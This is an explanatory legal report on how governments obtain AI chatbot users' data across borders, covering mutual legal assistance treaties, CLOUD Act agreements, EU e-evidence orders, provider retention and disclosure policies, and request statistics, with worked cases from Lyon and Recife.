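# How foreign governments can compel AI providers: mutual legal assistance, the CLOUD Act and the EU e-evidence rules

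## What does it mean for a foreign government to compel an AI provider?

A company that runs an AI service keeps records of what its users type and what its models answer, and investigators want those records as evidence. Most of the largest AI companies are American, but their users live almost everywhere, so the government that wants a record often has no direct power over the company that holds it. Three sets of rules cover this situation: mutual legal assistance treaties, agreements the United States makes under its 2018 CLOUD Act, and the European Union's e-evidence rules, which have applied since August 2026. Governments also ask AI companies to change how a model behaves. The *provider* is the company that runs the service and holds the data. It may be a separate legal entity from the *frontier developer*, the company that trained the model.

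Suppose a prosecutor in Lyon is investigating a fraud in which the suspect and victim both live in the city. The suspect seems to have drafted the fraudulent letters with a chatbot, and the prosecutor wants 30 days of the suspect's chats, which an American provider holds. If the provider were French, an ordinary domestic order would be enough. Shurson (2025), in *Investigative Jurisdiction*, discusses a similar case, a Paris murder whose suspect used an American email service, and finds it "somewhat arbitrary" that the choice of email service should subject the French police to US law. The choice of provider still matters because international law limits what French officials may do on American territory and, separately, American law limits what the company may give them.

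### Making rules and enforcing them

Lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules (prescriptive jurisdiction) from its power to enforce them (enforcement jurisdiction). A state may regulate its own nationals abroad and foreign conduct that has effects at home, but it may normally enforce those rules only within its own borders. In *The Case of the SS "Lotus"* (1927), the Permanent Court of International Justice held that no state may use its power inside another's borders unless some custom or treaty permits it. The court also left states free to apply their law, within their own territory, to events elsewhere.

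A Dutch fine shows the difference between the power to apply a law abroad and the power to enforce it there. The Dutch data protection authority fined Locatefamily.com, a company based in the United States, €525,000 for failing to appoint a representative in the EU, as EU data protection law requires. The authority could not collect the fine in the United States, because American courts generally do not enforce foreign taxes, fines or penalties. Kastlová (2024), in *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR*, a study for the EU's data protection board, concluded that such fines would almost certainly be unenforceable there. But the study covered only companies with no establishment, representative or assets in the EU. If a company has assets in Europe, the authority can seize them under local law, which matters a good deal for large AI providers with European offices.

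Shurson and Kohl disagree about whether a prosecutor who sends an order from Lyon to California is enforcing French law in California. Shurson thinks so, and describes this as the dominant view, because the order carries a threat of sanctions and is therefore already an exercise of compulsory state power. Kohl (2023), in *Fitbit health data, Apple's geodata and Google searches*, regards a data request as unexceptional if the requesting state makes it, or the company performs it, on that state's own territory. Belgian courts have used reasoning similar to Kohl's. When Yahoo refused a Belgian prosecutor's demand, Belgium's Court of Cassation found enough of a link to Belgian territory. It reasoned that no Belgian official had to leave the country, the offence of non-compliance took place where the data should have arrived, and Yahoo took an active part in the Belgian economy by offering its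 services there. A Belgian appeals court later ruled much the same way against Skype, a Luxembourg company, even though Luxembourg law forbade the disclosure.

The doctrinal question remains open, but it matters less to the provider than whether the state that issued the order can penalize refusal. A state can do so if the provider's subsidiary, bank account or employees are within its reach. Without any of these, it has no way to pressure the provider unless the provider fears losing access to its market.

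### Home states and blocking rules

A provider's *home state* is the country whose courts and police have direct power over it. Home states enforce their own orders and also forbid companies to obey some foreign ones. A *blocking rule* is a law that forbids a company to hand data to a foreign authority except through an approved channel. The most important one for AI is the US Stored Communications Act of 1986 (SCA), which limits when certain providers may disclose their users' communications and sets the legal process for compelling disclosure. Breaking rules of this kind can be a felony, according to *Untapping the Full Potential of CLOUD Act Agreements*, a policy brief by two former Google and Meta staff for CSIS, a Washington think tank. The brief also cites Article 48 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and a French statute that protects French interests.

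If Iran ordered Microsoft to wiretap a dissident's email, an example CSIS uses, the American blocking rule would give Microsoft a solid ground for refusing. But the rule also applies to friendly governments with purely domestic cases. Before the CLOUD Act, an American email provider generally could not give British police a British user's messages about a crime committed in Britain against a British resident. Our Lyon prosecutor is in that position now. The provider might be liable under French law if it refuses, and it is liable under US law if it agrees.

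### Content and non-content data

How hard it is for a prosecutor to get data depends on the type of data requested. *Content data* is what the user wrote or uploaded and what the model answered. *Non-content data* includes account details, payment records, IP addresses and times of use.

Congress wrote the SCA for email and remote storage, decades before chatbots, so it isn't obvious how the law applies to prompts and answers. Pfefferkorn (2026) argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that it covers them. For more than 20 years, courts have treated the traffic between a person's browser and a website as electronic communication, even with no human at the other end. They have also accepted search queries as contents, and prompts and answers look no different. A federal agent cited the SCA in an application for a warrant directed at OpenAI, which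 suggests that the government agrees, though Pfefferkorn concedes that the agent may have reused a template for email cases. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on analogy and on what agencies have done so far.

Providers already treat content and non-content data differently. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires American authorities to have a warrant or its equivalent for content, but only a subpoena for non-content data. The difference is larger for foreign police. The American statute lets providers give non-content records to anyone other than a "governmental entity", which it defines as American bodies only. A US provider may therefore volunteer a suspect's account details to police in Lyon, but not the chats. Shurson remarks that this quirk, perhaps unintended, makes such records easier for foreign police to get than for American police.

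The EU's e-evidence Regulation divides data differently, into subscriber data (identity, billing, type of service), traffic data (times, routes, log-ins, device location) and content data, which is everything else; EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2018)225* (2018) reproduces its articles. A prosecutor may sign an order for subscriber data, or for an IP address if the only aim is to identify a user. A judge must issue or approve an order for other traffic data or for content. Login times, which an American lawyer would group with billing records, therefore fall under the same rule as chats in the EU.

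### Where a provider is

A provider described as "American" may have its parent company, the subsidiary that contracts with the user, its servers, its staff and its users all in different countries. Shurson imagines a London investigation into an account with "CloudMail", an American company whose Irish subsidiary controls British accounts. The emails are on servers in Iceland, with some copies in Britain, and the subscriber records are in Ireland. Four countries have some claim to be the place where the evidence is.

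A government's reach is greatest when it has power over the parent company. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Regulatory Command Asymmetry* uses a Nigerian example to explain that the CLOUD Act applies to the corporate parent and covers any data the parent controls, including data that a subsidiary in Lagos holds on local machines.

Which company a foreign authority approaches depends on which subsidiary contracts with the user, so one service can have two home states. OpenAI serves most of the world through a US company, OpenAI OpCo, LLC, but people who live in the European Economic Area or Switzerland receive the service from OpenAI Ireland Limited, which operates under Irish law. If the Lyon suspect used ChatGPT, the prosecutor would be dealing with the Irish company, which has an American affiliate. A suspect in London would be a customer of the American company.

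The location of a provider's servers matters less than people tend to assume. In 2016 a US appeals court held that an SCA warrant could not reach emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland, but Congress reversed that result in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) defends the change as ordinary international practice, on the grounds that the Budapest Convention on cybercrime already required its members, then more than 60 countries, to be able to demand data controlled by a company on their territory, with no exception for data stored abroad. The e-evidence Regulation likewise applies regardless of where the data are stored. Providers constantly move data between data centres and split them into pieces, so a test based on storage location would often give an arbitrary answer, or none.

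The crudest way to compel a provider is to put pressure on its staff. CSIS reports that some governments, unable to get data from American companies by legal means, harassed and arrested their employees. A local sales manager may face the police over chats that only an engineer in California can access.

The user's location and nationality affect which government has a legitimate interest in the data. Foreign orders under a CLOUD Act agreement may not target US persons or anyone in the United States. According to Shurson, a foreign state has only a minimal interest in messages that a French person sent within France, but a much stronger one when the order concerns its own citizen. On that view, the Lyon prosecutor has about as strong a claim as a foreign authority can have, but the American blocking rule still applies.

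### Three channels for evidence

The oldest channel is the mutual legal assistance treaty (MLAT), under which one state uses its own courts and laws to gather evidence at another's request. The French *central authority*, the office that sends and receives such requests, would write to its American counterpart in the Department of Justice, and US officials would seek an order from a US court. That court's order would compel the provider, and the process can take many months.

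Under a *CLOUD Act agreement*, the United States lifts its blocking rule for a partner government, which may then send its own orders in serious criminal cases directly to US providers. Only the United Kingdom and Australia have such agreements, so a prosecutor in Lyon, for example, could not use this channel. The agreement itself does not oblige any company to comply, as the Department of Justice stresses. Any duty to comply has to come from the partner's own law.

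Within the EU, an authority in one member state can send a *European Production Order* directly to the establishment or legal representative that the provider has named in another, which must hand over the stored data. This route is attractive for an authority in Lyon if the provider's addressee is in, say, Ireland. The scheme may not cover every chatbot, because the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1543* (2023) leaves out services through which users can communicate only with the provider and for which storage is not a defining feature.

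### What falls outside the channels

Providers also disclose data voluntarily. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, normally insists on valid legal process but makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and OpenAI has a similar exception. OpenAI also says it may answer a foreign order directly if the order would bind a company in the requesting country and disclosure is consistent with US law. European legislators noted that member states increasingly relied on such direct cooperation. It can be fast, but the company decides whether to cooperate, and if it declines, the prosecutor has to use formal channels.

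Civil discovery, in which the parties to a private lawsuit demand documents, falls under separate law, and OpenAI has a separate procedure for it. CLOUD Act agreements exclude civil, administrative and commercial inquiries. The e-evidence Regulation covers only criminal proceedings and does not change the powers of civil courts and regulators. A data protection authority that wants a provider's records therefore cannot simply use a prosecutor's powers. Kastlová thinks it could use a criminal assistance treaty only if the breach was also a crime.

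Intelligence agencies collect information for purposes other than a particular prosecution. *Government AI is Coming for Your Data*, by the privacy group EPIC, says the US government collects vast amounts of foreign communications data under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* lists US national security requests under their own heading. For a user in Lyon this may be the most worrying form of access, but the United States is using power over its own companies, so no government foreign to the provider is compelling it.

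### Evidence orders and behaviour orders

An order to hand over stored evidence is legally different from an order to change a product. Suppose a French court reads the Lyon chats and then orders the provider to stop its chatbot from drafting similar letters. That order is a *behaviour order*, a legal demand that a provider change what a model does, restrict its outputs or withdraw it.

The request for chats concerned one account over 30 days that had already passed. An employee could satisfy it by copying a file, without changing the service. The behaviour order applies to future answers and has no natural end. It affects every user within its scope, nearly all of whom have nothing to do with the fraud, and if the provider cannot confine the change to France, it affects people in other countries too. The company that receives the order may also be unable to carry it out fully. A provider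 that licenses its model from someone else can filter answers or switch the service off, but it depends on the developer for retraining.

Some evidence orders require more than copying a file. A preservation request makes a provider keep records that it might otherwise delete. The warrant that Pfefferkorn analysed required OpenAI to identify the person behind certain known prompts, which means searching through other users' data. Such demands can be intrusive and reach into a company's systems, but they still produce records and do not change how the model answers questions.

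Governments can use the three channels only to obtain evidence. A European Production Order covers data that the provider has already stored when it receives the order. It does not cover data stored afterwards, let alone a future version of the model. CLOUD Act agreements are for obtaining information about serious crime, and mutual legal assistance treaties are for gathering evidence for a case. This limit had already come up with encryption, because requiring a company to be able to decrypt its users' messages dictates how it builds its product. That requirement was deliberately left out of both newer schemes. The EU Regulation contains no duty to decrypt, and CLOUD Act agreements must be neutral on the question, which leaves each government with whatever powers its own law allows.

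People who handle these demands also separate requests for data from demands to remove or restrict content. Woods (2018), in a survey of disputes over data and sovereignty, lists takedown orders separately from law enforcement requests for data. For AI, Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, a report on a discussion among companies, academics and civil society groups, likewise separates access to user data from restrictions on content or functionality. OpenAI's policy has a separate section on demands to remove or restrict content, which does not mention treaties or CLOUD Act agreements. The company considers the legal basis, its own terms of use and the effect on users' human rights, and then decides how far to comply.

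## What user data do AI providers hold, and how often do governments ask for it?

An evidence order can obtain only data the provider has kept. The Lyon prosecutor wants 30 days of chats, but the suspect's account probably holds much more, including data the suspect never typed.

### What a provider can produce

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) gives a fairly full list of the user data the company collects. Content includes prompts, uploaded files, images, audio, video, messages to other users and data from any service the user has connected. In its reports on government requests, OpenAI also counts the model's answers as content. Account records include the user's name, date of birth, login credentials, payment details and purchase history. OpenAI logs IP addresses, devices and access times, works out a rough location from the IP address, and collects a GPS position if the user shares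 one. Users who connect their phone contacts also give OpenAI an address book that may include people who have never used ChatGPT.

AI providers also create their own records about users. ChatGPT saves "memories", short notes that carry over from one chat to the next. OpenAI estimates users' ages, and on its free and Go plans it records which ads people look at and what seems to interest them. At the discussion that Abdalla reported, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that AI companies may keep other information they infer from conversations. It is unclear how the law would classify an inferred profile, but it would presumably count as content under the EU Regulation's catch-all definition.

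Providers also hold records from their safety systems. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), automated tools scan what users write and do, and trained staff read the flagged conversations in context. The staff may dismiss the flag, ban the account or escalate the case, and the company notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. A prosecutor could ask for the flag and the reviewer's assessment as well as the chat. Such records must exist in large numbers, since Anthropic (2026) reports banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of the year.

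The user data that providers hold is growing fastest with agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in other software on the user's behalf. OpenAI's newest agents, described in *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), are always on, have a computer each and work across whatever apps the user connects. O'Shaughnessy warned that an agent connected to email, workplace messaging or a browser may have access to private correspondence, browsing history, screenshots and login credentials, and that users may not realize how much it can access.

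A prosecutor can get only the data a provider keeps, which may be less than its agent sees. ChatGPT's browsing agent takes screenshots of a virtual browser. OpenAI keeps these and the agent's browsing history until the user deletes the chat, but it does not capture passwords that users type while they control the browser. Connecting an email account can leave a more lasting copy. Digital Applied (2026), a web agency's guide, quotes an OpenAI help page warning that ChatGPT may create an indexed copy of a connected Gmail account. If the Lyon suspect had connected one, the prosecutor might be able to get the same emails from either Google or OpenAI, under different company policies and perhaps from different countries. OpenAI's records would also include the suspect's correspondents, even if they had never used a chatbot.

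### Retention, deletion and encryption

ChatGPT keeps an ordinary conversation until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI removes "temporary chats" automatically within 30 days. If a suspect deletes everything today, investigators have about a month to obtain it, but a mutual legal assistance request can take many months. Investigators can send a preservation request in the meantime. OpenAI then holds a copy for 90 days under the American statute, and for another 90 on request. If the treaty process takes longer than six months, OpenAI may delete the copy before the order arrives.

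Even after deletion, OpenAI may keep the content of banned accounts, data it is legally required to retain, and payment records it needs for accounting. It also keeps a record of any erasure request, so a prosecutor may find proof that a suspect erased data even when the data is gone. Chats that OpenAI has already de-identified and used for training also remain, though they would be hard to link to a suspect.

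Business customers get different terms. Administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise accounts decide how long to keep their staff's conversations. Companies that build products on OpenAI's programming interface (API) can sign a zero data retention agreement. OpenAI says in *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) that it never logs inputs and outputs under these agreements. This is the strongest limit on compulsion available now, because the provider has no text to produce. But private users of ChatGPT can't get it, and it covers only prompts and answers, so the provider still has billing records. The customer may also keep its own copy. For example, a bank may store people's chats with its assistant even if the model provider doesn't.

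Zero retention also makes misuse harder to spot, because the provider keeps no past conversations to review. To address this, OpenAI previewed a system in August called Private Safety Processing, which is designed to monitor for risky activity while still discarding the customer's data (Willing, 2026, *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data*).

Encryption protects chatbot conversations less well than messages between people. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, observes that any company storing user data in a form it can read will eventually receive government requests for it. A messaging company can use end-to-end encryption to avoid holding readable messages, because it only carries them between users. A chatbot provider is itself the recipient, and its model cannot answer without a readable prompt.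 The provider could still encrypt the saved history with a key that only the user holds, and it could also use private processing, which runs the model inside isolated hardware that the provider's own staff cannot inspect. Participants in Abdalla's discussion thought the protection these techniques give depends on how a company implements them. A company that copies answers into an ordinary log, for example, has a readable record again.

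None of this protects a conversation on an unlocked phone. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes a vandalism case in which the suspect gave police a passcode and consented to a search. They found that he had asked ChatGPT about the consequences of smashing windshields. The Lyon prosecutor may likewise find it easiest to search the suspect's flat under French law, without involving the provider.

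### The New York Times preservation order

A court can also order a provider to stop deleting user data, and in 2025 a New York court did so for most ChatGPT users. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and they wanted the chatbot's output as evidence. On 13 May, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. According to Maatman, Donoho and Ryan in *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, this included chats that users had asked OpenAI to delete and data that privacy statutes gave them a right to erase. Wang thought it too early to weigh whether the order was proportionate, and a few days later she refused to reconsider it.

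The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without a zero retention agreement. It exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with such an agreement, so it mainly affected users with less bargaining power. OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he found it permissible to infer that some users would delete chats because they were using the model to infringe copyright.

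The two sides eventually negotiated an end to OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York entered the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) on 9 October, and the duty ended as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from requests that originated in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

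Europeans therefore got their exemption only at the end, after OpenAI had kept their deleted chats along with everyone else's for more than four months, regardless of EU law on erasure. The exemption also depends on where the request came from rather than where the user lives, so if our Lyon suspect deleted a chat during a trip to New York that summer, it may still be in the archive. The publishers had also listed nearly 90 website domains, some of them Spanish and British, and OpenAI agreed to go on preserving the output of accounts associated with them, wherever the requests originated.

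OpenAI says that only a small legal and security team can open the archive, and only to meet legal obligations. A valid criminal warrant imposes such an obligation, so the police could in principle obtain a chat that still exists only because of a copyright dispute that involved neither them nor the user.

### Searching for an unknown user by prompt

Investigators usually seek the chats of a known suspect, but in 2025 agents of Homeland Security Investigations, an American federal agency, already had some chats and wanted to identify the person who wrote them. That person was the administrator of several dark web sites that hosted child sexual abuse material, and the agents knew only an online username. The administrator had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared two prompts with some of the answers. The prompts were unrelated to the crimes. One was about what would happen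 if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*, according to the Congressional Research Service.

The agents then obtained a warrant that described its target by the Holmes prompt, its approximate date (18 April 2025) and ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI had to identify the account and disclose the user's names, credentials, session histories and IP addresses for that month. It apparently replied with a spreadsheet, and the government has since arrested a suspect. Forbes, which broke the story, called this the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data.

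Pfefferkorn calls this a "reverse prompt warrant", after the warrants that require Google to identify everyone who searched for a phrase or was near a place. She considers this one properly drawn, since two long and peculiar answers were very unlikely to match more than one account. Warrants for search terms are much less precise. A demand for everyone who googled the address of a burned house could identify the arsonist, but also party guests and a pizza courier.

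She worries about the next warrant. A company that can find one account by its prompt can presumably also list every account that entered a common prompt. OpenAI's policy requires a demand to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerns, and a demand for the accounts of everyone who asked about abortion pills, for example, would fail that test. But this is OpenAI's own rule, and no one outside the company knows how it would apply the rule under pressure or how far back it can search.

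This technique could help in the Lyon case if the prosecutor had no suspect. The victim would still have the fraudulent letters, which a chatbot may have written. A long letter is a much better search key than a short question, at least if the sender didn't edit it too heavily.

American courts have not settled whether such searches are lawful, and in May 2026 the Congressional Research Service knew of no binding federal decision on them. In June the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie*, a case about warrants for phone location data. The decision doesn't mention AI, but Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), writing for the legal directory Best Lawyers, think it weakens the government's argument that people give up their privacy when they type into a company's system. Also in June, a federal judge in Manhattan refused to quash a more conventional warrant for a securities-fraud defendant's ChatGPT records.

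Providers can also limit what they are able to hand over by changing what they store. Location warrants once made up more than a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States, and Google eventually reorganized its location data so that it could no longer comply with them. Pfefferkorn suggests that AI companies learn from this. But they would have more to lose than Google did, because much of a chatbot's usefulness comes from its record of past conversations.

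### How often governments ask

OpenAI and Anthropic publish half-yearly counts of government requests. Anthropic reported no requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. The table starts with OpenAI's report for late 2024, and the newest numbers come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page. Numbers in brackets show how many requests led the company to disclose data, where it has published that figure.

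| Company and period | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July–December 2024 | 57 (43, or 75%) | 13 (10, or 77%) | 1 (1) |
| OpenAI, July–December 2025 | 224 (146, or 65%) | 75 (62, or 83%) | 10 (1) |
| OpenAI, January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 (7, or 35%) | 2 (2, or 100%) | 0 |

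Government requests to OpenAI for user data rose from 71 to 794 in eighteen months. Pfefferkorn finds the number remarkably low for a service the size of ChatGPT, which had about 800 million weekly users in October 2025. She expects it to keep climbing as more agencies learn that the company can answer. One request may also cover several people, as in late 2025, when the 146 non-content disclosures involved 307 accounts.

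In that half-year OpenAI disclosed data more often in response to content requests than to non-content requests, even though content needs stronger legal process. This is probably because a judge has already checked a warrant, whereas an investigator or prosecutor can often issue a subpoena alone. Only one in ten emergency requests led to disclosure. Anthropic's numbers are too small for much of a comparison. The company also received seven preservation requests in late 2025, covering 29 accounts. As of its last update, on 23 July 2026, its transparency hub had figures on bans and child safety for the first half of the year but no report on government requests.

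Neither company's reports break requests down by country, so OpenAI's 794 could include hundreds of foreign requests or hardly any. The only requests they list separately for one government are American national security requests, because US law requires companies to report those in broad ranges. OpenAI received between 0 and 249 in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic received between 0 and 99 in 2024. OpenAI Ireland's separate *Transparency Report 2025* may give a partial European count, because the EU's Digital Services Act requires companies to count the orders they receive from each member state's authorities.

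Government requests account for a small part of what AI providers send to the police, and the companies send the rest without waiting for a demand. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for suspected child abuse material, and Anthropic sent 15,079. OpenAI also made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, though Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison.

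### What the companies ask of foreign police

OpenAI's policy, in force since 1 January 2026, directs each request to the OpenAI company, Irish or American, that serves the user. Every agency uses the same online portal and must specify the account, the kinds of record it wants and the period they cover. An email address is the most reliable identifier. OpenAI's guidance for civil litigants warns that it may be unable to find an account from a name, IP address, street address or phone number alone, and the same limit presumably applies to police requests.

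The American company may choose to answer a foreign order directly if the conditions described earlier are met and disclosure is consistent with human rights norms and OpenAI's own terms. If the company declines, the agency has to use a mutual legal assistance treaty, a CLOUD Act agreement or letters rogatory, which are formal requests from one country's courts to another's.

OpenAI's Irish company requires Irish police to bring a judicially authorized order for any user data, whereas its American company accepts a subpoena for account details. Police from anywhere else, including other EU countries, are supposed to go through their own governments and the Irish legal process, although the Irish company, like the American one, may choose to answer them directly. The policy took effect more than seven months before the e-evidence rules applied and does not mention European Production Orders.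 A company policy cannot override an EU regulation, so if the Regulation covers ChatGPT, the Lyon prosecutor can ignore the policy's instruction to go through the French and Irish governments.

OpenAI tells users about a demand before it discloses their data, unless the law forbids it from telling them. It may also withhold notice if telling the user would put someone in danger or be counterproductive, for example because an intruder has taken over the account. If a secrecy order delays notice, OpenAI notifies the user once the order expires. The policy doesn't specify whose law applies, which matters if a French judge orders secrecy but an American company holds the data.

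Anthropic makes similar promises about notice and says it challenges vague or overly broad requests. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, has a looser policy. xAI asks for "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant", which Pfefferkorn finds ambiguous because the policy does not say that content requires a warrant. In the one case she describes, the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts.

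Anthropic also encourages agencies to ask the customer for the data before asking Anthropic. This helps little if the customer is the suspect, because the police may not want to alert them. But if the suspect used Claude through an employer in Lyon, the prosecutor could serve an ordinary French order on the employer and would not need to get the data from the United States.

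## How does a request travel through a mutual legal assistance treaty?

If no employer or other customer can hand over the chats, a foreign prosecutor usually has to go through the provider's home country. Brazil, for example, has no CLOUD Act agreement, and its ChatGPT users are customers of OpenAI's American company. Suppose a prosecutor in Recife is investigating a man who sold fake investments to pensioners. A former partner has told the police that the man wrote his sales letters with ChatGPT, and the prosecutor wants his chats from March and April. US law stops OpenAI from sending them directly to her, so she needs the US government to obtain them.

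### Drafting the request

Brazil and the United States signed a mutual legal assistance treaty in 1997. The U.S. Senate's *Treaty with Brazil on Mutual Legal Assistance in Criminal Matters* (1998), which put the treaty before senators for approval, explains it article by article. The treaty covers investigations as well as trials. It gives private people no rights, so the suspect can't invoke it to block the request, and his lawyer can't use it to get other chats that might help the defence.

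The prosecutor must write the request in English unless the Americans agree otherwise. In an urgent case they may accept a request in another form, but Brazil must normally confirm it in writing within 30 days. She fills in the *Request for International Legal Cooperation in Criminal Matters*, a standard form from Brazil's Ministry of Justice and Public Security, giving her contact details and marking whether the case needs confidential handling. The ministry's Department of Asset Recovery and International Legal Cooperation, the Brazilian central authority, then sends the request to Washington.

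The statement of facts is the hard part, because an American judge will test it for *probable cause*, meaning a fair probability that the account contains evidence of the crime. The prosecutor has to explain how the police know the account is the suspect's, why chats from those two months should matter and where each fact comes from. The partner's statement, with dates and a copy of one letter, might be enough, but a remark that the suspect "uses AI a lot" would not be.

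For the *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* (2026), the EU agencies Europol and Eurojust asked judges and prosecutors in the EU about their cases in 2024. When naming their three main problems with requests to non-EU countries, 14% chose drafting the request, including meeting the American probable cause test, and 30% chose working out what data they could ask for. Knowing what to ask for may be harder with AI providers, since few investigators will think to request saved memories, an agent's screenshots or a safety reviewer's notes.

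### Review by the Department of Justice

The US central authority is the Attorney General, but the Justice Department's Office of International Affairs (OIA) does the work under the treaty. Its lawyers check the request first against the treaty and then against the law a judge will apply. If there are not enough facts to support a warrant, they ask for more, and each exchange goes back through the ministry in Brasília. OIA's Cyber Unit trains foreign prosecutors in American legal standards, presumably to reduce the number of these exchanges.

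The treaty allows the United States to refuse a request on three grounds: it concerns a purely military offence, it does not conform to the treaty, or carrying it out would harm US security or "similar essential interests". Before refusing, OIA must consult the Brazilian ministry about whether OIA could help subject to conditions. If OIA still refuses, it must give reasons. It may also postpone acting on a request that would interfere with an American investigation.

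Many assistance treaties also allow refusal for political offences, such as rebellion or sedition, but the US–Brazil treaty does not list this ground. If OIA thought a request was an attempt to punish a politician's supporters, it would probably have to cite essential interests to refuse it. That phrase is open to interpretation, and OIA is part of the executive branch, so its decision could depend on relations between the two governments.

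### The judge and the warrant

Once OIA is satisfied, a government lawyer applies to a federal judge under 18 U.S.C. § 3512, a 2009 statute on foreign requests for evidence. It lets the judge issue the same orders that American investigators use, including a warrant for stored communications under the SCA. The lawyer can file in Washington, D.C., wherever the provider is, so OIA doesn't have to pass the application to a local prosecutor's office. Neither the suspect nor the provider normally takes part at this stage.

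*Dual criminality*, the requirement that the conduct be a crime in both countries, probably applies to requests for chats even under a treaty that waives it. The treaty appears to waive it, since Secretary of State Madeleine Albright told the president, in a letter that the U.S. Senate document reproduces, that the two countries would help each other without regard to it. But § 3512 allows a search warrant only if the conduct, had it taken place in the United States, would be an offence punishable by more than a year in prison, and the statute seems to count an SCA warrant as a kind of search warrant. The treaty leaves room for this rule because it requires a search only when the request contains the information that would justify one under the law of the country carrying out the search.

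The test concerns what the suspect did, so the two countries need not define the offence in the same way. The Recife case passes easily, since selling fake investments by email or phone is wire fraud in the United States. Brazilian courts apply an even looser test to requests sent to Brazil, according to a guide from UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office. It is met if Brazil could punish the conduct with a criminal penalty or a regulatory fine.

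### How a speech case fails

Suppose the same prosecutor is investigating a man who used ChatGPT to draft appeals to shopkeepers not to serve members of a religious minority, then posted them. Brazil's racism law makes it a crime to incite discrimination based on race or religion, with a sentence of up to five years if the offence is committed on social media. She may have excellent evidence, including the posts, the account and a confession.

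She still won't get the chats, because a general appeal to discriminate would not be a crime in the United States. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the US Supreme Court held that the government may punish advocacy only if the speaker intends to incite imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Such an appeal falls well short of that, so the judge could not issue the warrant. OIA would probably have stopped the request before it reached a judge.

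The prosecutor might save part of the case in the consultation that the treaty requires. If one of the posts threatened to burn down a particular shop, which is a crime in both countries, she could resubmit a narrower request about that threat. She might also get the account details, because the felony test applies to search warrants and a provider may give non-content data to a foreign authority anyway. OIA could still refuse to help with those records by citing essential interests.

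Free speech conflicts seem to be much less common than delays. In the survey by Europol and Eurojust, 6% of EU judges and prosecutors named the First Amendment among their main problems with non-EU countries, while 73% named the length of the procedure. The 6% could understate how much evidence the First Amendment blocks, because prosecutors may not send requests they know will fail.

### Production, filtering and return

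The warrant binds the provider just as a domestic one would. OpenAI would find the account, extract the chats from March and April and send them to the American authorities. The company reserves the right to charge for this work, but such claims are rare so far. Just 8% of the EU judges and prosecutors had ever received one from a foreign provider. Under the treaty, the United States pays most other costs, including Brazil's legal representation, while Brazil pays for translation.

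If Brazil asks for confidentiality, the treaty requires the United States to use its best efforts to keep the request secret. That obligation doesn't bind OpenAI, so the American lawyer also needs to ask the judge for a nondisclosure order to stop the company from notifying the user. If OIA can't carry out the request without revealing it, it has to warn the ministry, and the prosecutor can then decide whether to go ahead.

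American officials then review the material and remove whatever falls outside the warrant. This can take a while for a chatbot account, because one long conversation may move from a sales letter to a divorce and a child's illness, and the officials have to decide which parts are evidence of fraud. OIA sends the remaining material to the ministry in Brasília, which forwards it to Recife. It comes with a certificate that makes the provider's business records admissible in a Brazilian court.

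The United States can ask Brazil to use the chats only in the investigation named in the request, and Brazil must comply if it accepts them on that condition. If the chats also reveal tax evasion, the prosecutor would then need American consent to use them in a tax case. The limit does not prevent disclosure that the constitution requires in a criminal prosecution, and it ends once the evidence has properly become public at trial.

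### How many requests there are, and how long they take

Over half of criminal investigations involve a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026). Most of these requests don't go through treaties. Europol and Eurojust counted 303,289 requests from EU authorities to a sample of large providers in 2024, about three and a half times as many as in 2018. The authorities sent these requests directly to the companies, which answer voluntarily and mostly with non-content data. Of the police officers surveyed, 57% used direct requests most often and 14% used mutual legal assistance. Judges and prosecutors rely on treaties much more. In the EU, 63% of them named treaties as a main method, as did 95% of a small group from elsewhere.

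In the 2024 survey, 8% of EU police officers listed AI platforms among the services most relevant to their investigations, up from none the year before.

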